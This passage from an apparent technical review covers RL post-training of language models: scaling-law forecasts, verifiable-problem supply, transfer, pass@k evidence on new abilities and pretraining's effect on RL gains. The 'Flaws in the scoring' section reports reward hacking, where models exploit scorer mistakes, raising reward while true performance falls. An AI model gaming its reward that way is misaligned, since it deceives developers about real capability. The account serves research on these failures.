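This is good evidence that RL with a stable recipe is predictable, but the tests were easier than they sound because the forecast covered a stretch in which the score hardly moved. According to the curve fitted to the largest run, the model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000. The forecast did correctly predict that the curve would stay flat, whereas a power law that the team fitted to the same first half put the ceiling at 1.0, a perfect score, when the real curve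 levelled off near 0.65.

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, nevertheless found that a power law without a lower ceiling described their runs very well. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics and measured the share of test problems that each model got wrong, *L*. Their law for a model with *N* parameters is

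log *L* = −*k*(*N*) × log *C* + *E*(*N*),

where *k* is the learning efficiency and *E* sets the starting level. If *k* were 0.1, for example, each tenfold increase in compute would cut the errors by 21%, from 50% to 40% and then to 32%. The law also fitted Llama 3 models. It is the formula that misled the Meta team, with the ceiling fixed at 100%. The likeliest explanation for the conflict is that the runs of Tan and colleagues ended before any levelling off became visible.

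Several papers from 2026 use a simpler log-linear law, in which each tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same number of points. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, derive this law as an approximation to the S-curve before the curve flattens. They trained small models to play chess and used puzzles as the RL task, with too little compute for most runs to level off. Such runs can't identify the ceiling, *A*, because many values of *A* fit the early part of the curve about equally well.

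In the worked example, the two laws give similar predictions just beyond the measured range but very different ones at much higher compute. Suppose a developer has measured the faster method only between 0.32 and 3.2 units of compute, where the score rises from 0.30 to 0.50. A log-linear law through those points predicts 0.57 at twice the highest compute measured, close to the true value of 0.55. At 100 units it predicts 0.82, which is far above the true value of 0.60 and also above the ceiling.

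Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the log-linear and S-curve laws directly. They fitted both curves to the first 200 training steps of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, then continued to step 350, nearly twice the compute used for the fit. Within the first 200 steps, the curves were often almost identical. Beyond that, the forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for the average over all benchmarks, but less so for coding and planning. Neither law was consistently more accurate. A run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the log-linear law, while one on mathematics and code began to level off, as the S-curve predicts.

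A fitted curve assumes fixed conditions, as *DeepSeek-R1*'s jump at step 8,200 shows. A longer answer limit, a new set of problems or a different base model starts a new curve. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) therefore treats the laws of Khatri and Tan as "a reading device rather than a universal law", useful for asking whether a gain came from a higher ceiling, faster progress toward the ceiling or a change in measurement. The longest forecast by the Meta and Qwen teams reached 2.8 times the compute used to fit the curve, so a company that plans to use ten times as much compute for RL is extrapolating well past that.

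### The supply of problems

RL with verifiable rewards needs problems whose answers a program can check, and these are far scarcer than text. DeepSeek's reasoning set had fewer than 90,000 problems, including 26,000 in mathematics, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 8,000 bugs to fix in real software projects. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to check. DeepSeek's R1 trailed OpenAI's o1 on one test of practical software engineering and roughly matched it on another. DeepSeek expected the next version to do better because R1's training had included very little RL data for software engineering.

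Making a problem checkable can take a lot of work. DeepSeek collected 7,655 competition programming problems whose official tests were not public. It had an earlier model write programs to generate test inputs, used correct solutions to filter out invalid tests, and then kept the tests that caught errors in wrong solutions. A task that takes many steps in a web browser or a company's code needs a simulated environment and a way to judge the outcome.

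Reusing problems helps more in RL than reusing text does in pretraining. Tan and colleagues kept the total amount of training constant while using smaller and smaller sets of problems. Going over each problem up to 25 times did no significant harm, but at 100 times the models overfitted. The comparable limit for pretraining text was about four passes. The difference may be partly because the model writes new attempts on every pass in RL, so it doesn't train on the same tokens again. Reuse can't replace harder problems, though, because a model learns nothing more from a problem it always solves.

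### Flaws in the scoring

RL reinforces whatever earns a high score, including behavior that exploits mistakes in the scoring, which is known as reward hacking. DeepSeek saw this when it used a second model, trained on human-style preferences, to score how helpful R1's answers were. As training went on, the reward kept rising while performance on programming competitions fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final RL stage, and did not use scoring models for reasoning problems.

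Scores from a program are harder to exploit but can still reward flawed work. DeepSeek's mathematics check covers only the final answer, so a response that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning gets the full reward. On a multiple-choice question with four to eight options, a random guess is right 12.5 to 25% of the time. In programming, the reward depends on passing the tests, which may not cover everything the task requires.

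More compute can worsen the effects of a flaw in the scorer, because more attempts give the model more chances to find it. A scaling curve will not reveal the problem if it is based on the same scorer's results. The developer needs a separate test, such as the programming competitions DeepSeek used.

### Narrow transfer

The scaling laws of Khatri et al. and Tan et al. describe performance on problems from the same collection as the training problems. The gains also carry over to other mathematics problems. Khatri et al. saw AIME scores rise steadily with compute, and Tan et al. found improvement on mathematics tests from school to competition level. But Tan's models improved only marginally on code and science questions, and the larger ones got worse at logic puzzles.

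Cheng and colleagues found that whether training in one subject improves performance in others also depends on the model. They trained the Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems improved Qwen's coding without improving everything else. A developer who wants a generally better model therefore can't count on a large RL run in one subject, and has to find problems in many subjects.

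R1-Zero's broad gains don't contradict this. It improved in mathematics, programming and graduate-level science, but DeepSeek's training problems covered all three.

### Less variety in the answers

RL makes successful answers more likely, which also makes a model's answers more alike. Entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, fell during training in every run by the Meta team. Cheng and colleagues collected 16 answers from the Qwen model to each of 240 questions, before and after RL, and had a language model group them by approach. The average number of distinct approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. For one programming problem, the base model used three methods, but after RL all 16 answers used the same one.

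Relying on fewer methods mostly helps a user who wants one reliable answer, but it can lower pass@k when *k* is large. It can also slow further learning, because RL has few chances to reward a method that has become rare. Attempts that all follow one method are also more likely to succeed or fail together, and the model learns nothing from a group of attempts with identical scores.

Falling entropy doesn't by itself show that a training run can't improve the model further. In the Meta experiments, entropy fell by nearly the same amount at each step with batches of 768 and 2,048 attempts, yet the model trained with larger batches did much better on other tests throughout.

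### Wider tasks and longer runs

Because of these limits, many developers train on a wider mix of tasks, but the evidence that this raises the ceiling is weak. In the experiments of Cheng and colleagues, the run on mathematics and code levelled off sooner than the run on mathematics alone. When Khatri and colleagues added code, the fitted ceiling in mathematics was 0.595, compared with 0.610 for mathematics alone, a difference within the margin of error. The model also learned to program in the same run, with a ceiling of 0.615 on the coding problems. Added variety therefore seems to help mainly by teaching more skills, and less by raising the ceiling on each one.

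The ProRL study supports longer training. As Khatri and colleagues describe it, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours on a mix of reasoning tasks. It came to rival larger models on some benchmarks and used solution strategies that its base model had not shown. The run needed special measures to stay stable, including entropy controls and occasional resets.

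Instability often ends runs early. In the Meta team's comparison, a recipe modelled on DeepSeek's broke down after about 6,000 GPU-hours as more answers hit the length limit and got cut off. Training typically became unstable once this happened to 10 to 15% of answers. A more stable recipe can therefore reach much higher scores simply because the run can continue. Once a recipe is stable, adding more steps alone helps less. Fitting the curve to all 100,000 GPU-hours of the largest run put the score ceiling at 0.655, close to the 0.645 estimated from the first half. The changes that clearly raised the ceiling were longer answers, larger batches and a larger model.

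## Whether reinforcement learning gives a model abilities its base lacks

A higher score after RL could mean that the model has learned something new, or only that it now does reliably what its base model did occasionally. Researchers usually try to distinguish the two with pass@k, which measures how often a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. If the base model solves a problem even once in many attempts, they conclude that RL has only made that solution more likely. If only the RL-trained model ever solves it, RL may have added an ability. Published results conflict, largely because they come from different problems, training runs and numbers of attempts.

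### How a better model can solve fewer problems

Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each with a probability of 0.05. After RL, the model solves the first with a probability of 0.9 and never solves the second. The scores are:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 14 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

Reinforcement learning has made the model nine times as accurate on a single attempt, but the base model solves more when both get 14 or more attempts at each problem. This can happen if the two problems need different methods and training rewarded only the method for the first.

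The same crossing occurs in real models. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RL, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Yue and colleagues used six mathematics benchmarks to test Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. Another group had trained these models by RL on GSM8K and MATH problems, with no fine-tuning first. Yue and colleagues also tested other before-and-after pairs on programming and on mathematics problems with pictures.

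The RL models did better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up and moved ahead after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Two stronger RL models led their bases by nearly 30 points on AIME 2024 at first, but still fell behind as the number of attempts grew. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of that competition's 30 problems at least once, while the RL version solved 19, all among those 23. In a batch of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RL model solved 20, including one that the starting model missed.

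Yue and colleagues concluded that current RL makes a model sample its existing solutions more efficiently but doesn't extend its reasoning beyond the base model's. They attribute this to RL's reliance on pretraining, which steers attempts towards sensible text but also keeps them close to what the base model would write. Without that steering, random exploration would almost never earn a reward, because a model can continue a text in vastly more ways than a Go player can move. Distillation doesn't have this limit. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 stayed clearly above its base as the number of attempts grew, presumably because it learned new methods from R1's solutions.

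They also followed one model during training. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen on 2,000 problems from a collection called Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

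Most of the loss in pass@256 came after step 150. By then single-attempt accuracy on the test problems had nearly stopped rising, while accuracy on the training problems kept climbing. With 128 problems per step, 450 steps amount to about 29 passes over the training set, so the model was probably overfitting to those problems, which may explain some of the loss. When the team compared six RL algorithms, three left pass@256 on the test problems slightly above the base model's 69.1, though by at most 0.6 points. These results are strong evidence that RL on a small set of mathematics problems adds little coverage (the share of problems a model can solve in many attempts), but weaker evidence that RL has to reduce it.

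### Correct answers from faulty reasoning

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* final answers is right, even if the reasoning behind it is wrong. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of producing the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. Some of the base models' success at large *k* could come from lucky guesses.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had solved 25 such problems, 24 of them at least once by valid reasoning. On AIME 2024, after the team removed problems that were easy to guess, the base model had a valid solution to five of the six problems that the team could judge clearly. Guessing is much harder in programming, where a solution has to pass every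 test, and the base model overtook the trained one there too when both had enough attempts.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) checked the reasoning on a much larger scale. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K (CoT stands for chain of thought), counts an attempt as a success only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. Another model judged each chain of reasoning several times, and the researchers read some of the hardest cases themselves. They compared the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base with DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RL-trained version of it that Yue's study also included.

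The base model again caught up on ordinary pass@k, but on the stricter measure the RL model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which was released after the base model's training data cutoff, so the base model couldn't have memorised its solutions. The advantage was less apparent on two easier benchmarks, where the base model soon found valid solutions, and RL brought no improvement on Minerva. The judge was a model with only 8 billion parameters, and its repeated checks sometimes gave different results.

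The same study explains why RL can improve reasoning even though the reward depends only on the answer. Suppose a share *p* of the attempts reason correctly. Correct reasoning leads to the right answer with probability α, and faulty reasoning with a lower probability β. If σ is the standard deviation of the scores, the average GRPO advantages are:

correct reasoning: (1 − *p*)(α − β)/σ

faulty reasoning: −*p*(α − β)/σ

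If *p* is 0.1, α is 0.9 and β is 0.05, these come to about 2.2 and −0.25. On average, training therefore makes correct reasoning more common, even though it also rewards some lucky guesses. The argument fails where a misconception gives right answers more often than sound reasoning does. It also needs *p* to be above zero, because RL can't reinforce reasoning that never occurs. So the proof is compatible with Yue's view that RL selects from what the base model already produces.

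When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, valid solutions on AIME 2024 became noticeably more common within the first 20 steps. A gain that fast looks more like an existing ability becoming reliable than the model learning a new one. The lucky-guess objection therefore weakens the claim that RL reduces what a model can do on hard mathematics, but it doesn't show that RL has taught the model new mathematics.

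### Longer and broader training

Another objection is that Yue's main experiments used too little training data. Nathan Lambert, a researcher quoted in The Decoder's report on the study, said GSM8K and MATH were good for controlled comparisons but "not great for showing the fundamental limits of RL training". He argued that OpenAI and others had shown that scaling up RL was crucial, and that such narrow training sets don't allow this. Yue replied that the study had focused on models trained by RL directly from the base, whereas OpenAI's models had presumably had extra fine-tuning and distillation.

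ProRL, a 2,000-step run on mixed reasoning tasks, is the best-known evidence that longer training changes the result. The ProRL team reported that its model solved problems the base model never solved, but acknowledged that pass@k can also fall. According to Wen and colleagues, the team suspected that earlier experiments had covered a single subject and stopped before real exploration could begin. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) note in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* that the gains were on synthetic reasoning tasks where the base model was weak.

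Whether a problem counts as "never solved" also depends on the number of attempts. If a model fails a problem 1,000 times in a row, we can be 95% confident only that its chance of success on each attempt is below about 0.3%. The base model might have solved some of ProRL's new problems with 100,000 attempts, and no test of this kind can rule that out. But ProRL does show that long RL can make some practically unsolvable problems solvable.

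Yue's crossing isn't universal in programming either. Wen and colleagues cite the AceReason-Nemotron study, which found statistically significant gains in pass@k up to 1,024 attempts. Its RL model kept its lead on a recent set of LiveCodeBench problems, where guessing hardly helps.

### Combining known skills

Some of the clearest evidence for new abilities comes from tasks that combine old ones. For example, a model might know how to reverse a word and how to remove its vowels, but be unable to do both in sequence. Yuan, Chen and colleagues argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that models can learn such combinations through RL, and that this counts as a new skill.

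In Yuan and colleagues' most striking result, a model that had practised combining skills in one task by RL could then combine the skills of a second task, without any RL on combined problems from that task. This worked only if the model had already learned the second task's individual skills. They report that ordinary next-token training on the same data didn't have this effect. In a comment posted with *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, they add that the pass@k gap may shrink on easy problems but widens on difficult ones, so a test set of mostly easy problems could hide the new skill.

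*Composition-RL* (2026) tests a related idea on mathematics. Its training problems join two existing ones, so that the model needs the answer to the first before it can solve the second. Models trained this way did better on chains of three problems, which were longer than any in their training:

| Model size | Ordinary RL | RL on two-part problems |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3 | 69.4 |
| 8 billion | 46.4 | 73.7 |
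| 14 billion | 70.1 | 80.4 |
| 30 billion | 58.5 | 78.4 |

These figures, which are average accuracy over eight attempts per problem, show that training on combinations carries over to longer ones. Eight attempts are too few to tell whether the base models would have solved the same problems in a thousand.

How well a model learns to combine skills through RL depends on the structure of the combination as well as its length. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied the Countdown puzzle, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They represented each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. After RL, models could solve puzzles with more numbers than they had seen in training, and they used tree shapes that were new to them. They learned balanced expressions such as (8 − 2) × (3 + 4) before deeply nested ones, and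 kept having trouble with expressions such as 9 − (8 / (1 + 3)), where most of the calculation is nested on the right.

*OMEGA* (2025) reports less encouraging results. Its RL models often scored above 69% on separate mathematics skills but almost always failed when a problem required combining two of them. They succeeded only when the two skills were closely related and training had reinforced both enough. On problems that required a qualitatively different strategy, accuracy mostly stayed near zero. Practicing skills separately thus seems much less effective than practicing combining them, and inventing an unfamiliar strategy is harder still.

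### Models whose pretraining is known

A solution that looks new after RL may have been in the base model's pretraining text, and with ordinary models nobody can say exactly what that text contained. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by training 100-million-parameter models from scratch on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated word problems. They measured difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations, and pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

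They then trained copies of the model by RL on problems of different difficulty. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, which was already close to its maximum. When they trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, pass@128 rose on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had scored close to zero. The largest gain was 42%. RL on problems that were too easy or far too hard helped less.

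Zhang and colleagues conclude that RL extends ability when pretraining has left room for improvement and the RL problems lie at the "edge of competence", where the model usually fails but not always. This fits how GRPO works, since it learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. It could also explain why studies on standard mathematics and code, which pretraining covers heavily, often find no gain at large *k*, while studies on unfamiliar puzzles do find one. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects* derives a similar condition mathematically, finding that RL keeps improving with more data as long as the tasks aren't too hard for the model to learn from.

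In another experiment, the team put the same arithmetic into two story settings, such as zoo animals and schools, and varied how much of the pretraining data came from the second. Pretraining included problems of every length in the first setting but only the simplest, with two operations, in the second. RL then used both settings equally. When the second setting made up none of the pretraining data, or only 0.1%, RL failed to transfer the skill to it. With 1%, the model learned to solve even problems with 20 operations in that setting. RL could teach the model to combine simple steps into long solutions, but only if pretraining had included enough simple examples in the same setting.

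Mid-training can also supply what is missing. Zhang and colleagues divided a fixed compute budget between mid-training (next-token training on problems with 11 to 14 operations) and RL on the same range. They estimated that one RL problem with six attempts uses about as much compute as 20,000 tokens of mid-training. On problems in that range, pass@1 was highest when RL received only 20% of the budget. On the hardest problems, with 15 to 20 operations, it was better to use most of the budget for RL after a modest amount of mid-training, which beat RL alone by 10.8%. Whether RL extends a model's ability therefore depends partly on the training just before it.

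RL may still be unable to give a model an entirely new method. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on an unfamiliar form of arithmetic, in which scrambled symbols stand for the numbers 0 to 10 and results wrap around after 10. Some problems gave the starting number and asked for the result, and others did the reverse. One version of the model learned only to work forwards, another only backwards, and a third saw both methods. All three scored about 80% before RL. The third did no better because it chose between the methods at random and picked the wrong one half the time.

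After RL on longer problems, the version that knew both methods learned which one suited each type of problem and reached at least 95%. The forward-only version levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only version at about 50%. Each made essentially no progress on the type of problem that didn't suit its method, and neither discovered the other method. RL also made the models more accurate on long problems when using methods they already knew, but only if the RL problems were harder than the fine-tuning examples.

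Krishnamurthy and colleagues see RL as selecting and improving strategies, not creating them. Their runs lasted at most 1,000 steps on 1,024 problems, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model, so a longer or less constrained run might have produced the missing method. Their result doesn't contradict the gains that Zhang and colleagues found, because those came from combining operations the model could already perform into longer solutions. Both studies suggest that RL can help a model solve problems it wasn't trained on if the model already has the necessary components. But both used small models and artificial tasks, and the components are hard to identify in a large model.

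### Coverage can rise without a new strategy

Work from 2026 makes pass@k harder to use as a test of whether RL adds new abilities. Cheng and colleagues compared models before and after RL at 1,024 attempts. RL most often raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024, as Yue had found, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning task where the base model rarely succeeds, training the Qwen model on mathematics raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. The Gemma model also solved more BoxNet problems in 1,024 attempts, even though its pass@1 fell. On a set of programming contests, adding coding problems to Qwen's training reversed the direction of the change in its coverage.

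In their explanation, a model solves a problem by choosing a strategy and then executing it. RL can change how often the model picks each strategy without adding new ones. Pass@k is most sensitive to problems whose chance of success per attempt is around 1/*k*. If RL raises that chance from 0.01% to 1%, the chance of solving the problem in 1,000 attempts rises from about 10% to nearly 100%. If RL lowers it from 1% to 0.01%, the chance over 1,000 attempts falls by the same amount. The model hasn't entirely gained or lost a strategy in either case, so a change in pass@k doesn't prove that RL created or destroyed one.

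Cheng and colleagues also found that 12.7% of the RL model's solutions used an approach that was absent from the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. On one programming problem, all 16 base attempts compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the 16 RL attempts used a faster binary search. But 16 attempts are a small sample. A strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time would have a 44% chance of being missing from all 16. The base model also used binary search on other problems, so RL may just have taught it when to apply that method.

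### When a more likely solution becomes a new ability

Whether RL only elicits latent abilities depends on what counts as latent. In principle, a language model gives almost any sequence of tokens some probability, including a correct proof of a theorem it doesn't understand. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random tokens would produce a correct solution. If any chance above zero counts as having an ability, RL can never add a new ability, and the claim that it only elicits them is true by definition. The claim can be tested only if the number of attempts is limited.

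Suppose a base model solves a problem once in a million attempts. For the larger Olmo 3, generating a million answers of 10,000 tokens each takes about 6.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so solving about 1,650 such problems would take as much compute as its whole pretraining. The user would also need a way to recognise the one correct answer among the million. If RL makes the model succeed half the time, then in practical terms it has given the model a new ability.

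The starting chance of success still matters for predicting how far RL can go. RL can learn almost nothing from a success that occurs once in a million attempts. R1-Zero's run of 5.3 million attempts would have found about five such successes if it had spent them all on problems this hard. RL is unlikely to solve these problems directly, but it can reach them by training on easier ones first. Suppose a task has 200 steps and the model gets each one right 93.3% of the time. It then completes the task about once in a million attempts. If practice on shorter tasks raises the reliability of each step to 99.5%, it completes the long task 37% of the time. Hardly anyone would say that the base model could do the task, even though it could already do every individual step.

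Both sides can therefore be right about the same training run. RL reinforces only what appears in the model's own attempts, so each step selects from what the model can already produce. But training also changes the model, and after a thousand steps it may attempt things that were out of reach at the start. The experiments on combined skills show small advances of this kind. They don't show whether such advances can add up to methods that the base model would practically never produce. *OMEGA* and the forward-only model are both evidence that some abilities are too far from the base model's for the training tried so far to reach.

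Some narrower points in this dispute are settled. RL on familiar mathematics mainly makes a model more reliable, and it can make rarely used solutions harder to find. RL can also let a model solve longer and more complex problems, if the base model has the component skills and the training problems are at the right level of difficulty. The claim that post-training only elicits existing abilities is therefore a fair description of many published runs but too strong as a general rule.

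### From small open models to frontier runs

Most of these experiments used models with no more than 32 billion parameters, mainly because RL is expensive, as Wen and colleagues note. Several used only a few thousand training problems. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, more than 20 times as long as Yue's longest run, and on a far larger base model. None of these studies compares a leading company's current model with its base over many attempts.

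The conditions that Zhang and colleagues identified suggest that RL has more scope to extend ability in frontier runs. A stronger base model has more skills for RL to combine, and it occasionally solves harder problems, which gives RL successes to reinforce. Developers also train models on long tasks with tools, which a base model would seldom finish even in 1,000 attempts. Better reliability can raise coverage most on these tasks. Yue and colleagues suggested that training with many rounds of interaction, in which the model acts and sees the result, might overcome the limit they had found.

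Scaling up training could also make the narrowing worse. In Yue's experiments, coverage kept falling as training went on, and a company that rewards single-attempt accuracy has little reason to preserve methods the model rarely uses. Broader training sets may offset this, but Cheng and colleagues saw opposite effects on programming contests, so the outcome is hard to predict.

A company with both the base model and the RL model could test this directly. It would give them the same large number of attempts at problems written after pretraining ended, check the reasoning as well as the answers, and repeat the test during the RL run. The base model would also need worked examples in its prompt or light fine-tuning on the answer format. Yue and colleagues deliberately gave their base models no examples, and many of the answers were badly formatted or made no sense. In such a comparison, some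 of RL's apparent gain could come simply from the model learning to give coherent answers in the right format.

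## How the base model sets the return on post-training

RL teaches a model mainly through problems it solves some of the time, so how much RL adds depends on the base model. Better base models score higher after RL in almost every experiment, but they don't always gain more from it.

### Pretraining and RL in one formula

Measuring how the base model affects the return on RL is expensive with ordinary language models because each data point needs a pretraining run and an RL run. Shen and colleagues therefore used chess, which small models can learn and where a program can check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on up to 52 billion tokens of human games, at four tokens per move. They then fine-tuned the models on puzzles with reasoning traces that list several possible continuations before the chosen one. In RL, a model got a reward of 1 if it found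 every move of a solution and 0 otherwise. The main analysis covers 36 base models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, each with its own RL run.

A model's loss after pretraining closely predicted its score after RL. The rank correlation between the two was 0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOP of RL and 0.99 at 10²⁰. Loss predicted scores less closely before RL. So RL didn't equalize the base models, and more RL made their final ranking follow the quality of pretraining more closely.

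The number of pretraining tokens also affected how fast a model improved. The team combined the two findings in one law:

score = *f*(*L*) + *g*(*N*, *D*) × log₁₀(*C* / 10²⁰)

*L* is the pretraining loss, *N* the number of parameters, *D* the number of pretraining tokens and *C* the RL compute in FLOP. *f*(*L*) = 0.031 + 129.85 × e^(−12.85*L*) is the score after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL, and *g* is the gain in score from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Shen and colleagues refitted the law repeatedly, leaving out one model size each time. In these fits, ten times as many pretraining tokens raised *g* by 0.016 to 0.019, and ten times as many parameters raised it by 0.004 to 0.014.

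They also fitted a curve to the scores before RL, so the two fits together show what RL added at different levels of pretraining loss. These figures are for puzzles of medium to high difficulty:

| Pretraining loss | Score before RL | Score after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 2.3 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 2.3 |
| 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 2.5 |

On these puzzles, RL came closer to multiplying the score than to adding a fixed amount, so a better base model gained more points from the same RL compute. The ratios are approximate because the curve fits the starting scores only loosely. Shen and colleagues estimate that the loss for chess can't fall below 0.412, where *f* gives 0.68. If the formula holds that far out, even perfect pretraining would leave the score well below 1 at this amount of RL.

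RL on the 20-million-parameter models ran long enough for performance to level off. The estimated ceilings ranged from 0.12 to 0.47 across ten base models of this size, and those with lower pretraining loss had higher ceilings. More pretraining therefore raised both the starting point for RL and the ceiling.

Shen and colleagues then looked for the best split of a fixed compute budget between pretraining and RL. With a small budget, nearly all of it should go to pretraining, because RL does little for a weak base. As the budget grows, pretraining brings smaller returns and RL should get a larger share. In the measured runs of the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32%. When the fitted law is used to optimize model size as well, the best share for RL is about 20% at the budget where the best model has 50 million parameters and 28% where it has 680 million. The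 score changes little near the best split, so the exact percentage matters less than the upward trend.

That advice applies to single-attempt accuracy. On pass@16, the larger models gained almost nothing from RL, and further pretraining was often the better use of compute. On hard puzzles, RL sometimes raised the probability of a correct move that had started below 5%, but it also made the model more likely to choose wrong moves it already preferred.

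The percentages shouldn't be applied directly to language models, because doubling the number of tokens cuts the data term of the loss by 38% in chess but by only 18% in the original fit for text. The law's typical error was 0.019 when predicting the scores of runs left out of the fit, but it rose to 0.048 when the team left out the largest model size and predicted its scores from the smaller models.

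The shares are also measured in FLOP, not processor time. Shen and colleagues report that 2,000 RL steps on a 50-million-parameter model took about 160 GPU-hours on Nvidia H200s. Based on the batch size and maximum answer length, those steps used at most about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or roughly 1% of what the chips could theoretically do in that time. Small models use hardware especially inefficiently, but Olmo 3's RL stage showed the same kind of gap between FLOP and processor time.

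A smaller experiment on mathematics supports the main pattern. The team pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on 200 billion tokens and took 14 checkpoints, the earliest at 10 billion tokens. Each then went through the same 5-billion-token learning-rate decay, the same fine-tuning and the same kind of RL. Checkpoints with more pretraining reached higher final scores and improved faster during RL. This is close to a direct test of the claim that the late stages produce most of the final ability by themselves, because if they did, the early checkpoints would have scored about as high as the late ones.

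### The best score at a given pretraining budget

Controlled experiments like this one use small models and a single recipe. Zhang and colleagues at Harvard and Stanford instead gathered test scores for thousands of open models that many groups had post-trained. About 5,000 scores came from existing collections, and the team tested more than 2,000 further models itself. The team asked what score a developer could reach by post-training a model that had been pretrained with a given amount of compute.

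The best score on record would be a poor answer, because a few odd models could distort it. The study estimates a capability boundary, the score that 98% of models with that much pretraining compute don't exceed. If *z* is the base-10 logarithm of the pretraining FLOP, the boundary is

*q*(*z*) = *y*₀ + *H* / (1 + e^(−(*a* + *bz*))).

This is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, which starts near *y*₀ and levels off at *y*₀ + *H*. *b* can't be negative, so more compute never lowers the boundary. The fitting program finds the four constants by penalising the curve 49 times as heavily for being below a model's score as for being above it by the same amount. This pushes the curve up until about 98% of the models lie below it.

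The table gives the boundary at 10²⁴ FLOP, about the pretraining compute of the larger Olmo 3:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary at 10²⁴ FLOP | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 83% | Some |
| BBH | Mixed reasoning tasks | 70% | Little |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge, in a harder version of MMLU | 56% | Little |
| MATH, level 5 | The hardest competition problems in MATH | 54% | A steady rise |
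| MuSR | Multistep reasoning about stories | 54% | Little |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Little |

To see whether the boundary moved, the team fitted it to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. On the four stable benchmarks, the share of newer models below the old boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, too many newer models exceeded the old boundary.

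Base models already scored close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, so the best post-training added little there, but they scored far below it on MATH and IFEval. Post-training therefore brings large gains in mathematics and instruction following, but a developer who wants a model to know more has to improve the base model.

In a second fit, the estimated boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% in mathematics and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro between the start and end of the data. The fit implies that doubling the parameters at the end of the period would raise the boundary to about 96% in mathematics and about 60% on MMLU-Pro. Small models can therefore score close to the maximum on this mathematics test, but larger models still have a clear advantage on knowledge.

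Some of the mathematics gain probably came from pretraining, though. Among the newly tested models, the mathematics boundary rose mainly at high pretraining compute, with little sign of a rise at low compute. This is consistent with the success of small models, because a model with few parameters can still have a lot of pretraining. For example, training a 13-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than the pretraining of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. A good result from a small model therefore doesn't mean that post-training made up for limited pretraining.

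If a small model was distilled from a stronger model's solutions, the horizontal axis leaves out the compute used to create the stronger model. Leaked test questions could also raise scores. Zhang and colleagues checked whether models released after AIME 2025 scored unusually high on it, given their scores on a set of MATH problems. They found no clear sign of inflated scores, but all the models were newer than MATH, so the check can't rule out leaked MATH questions.

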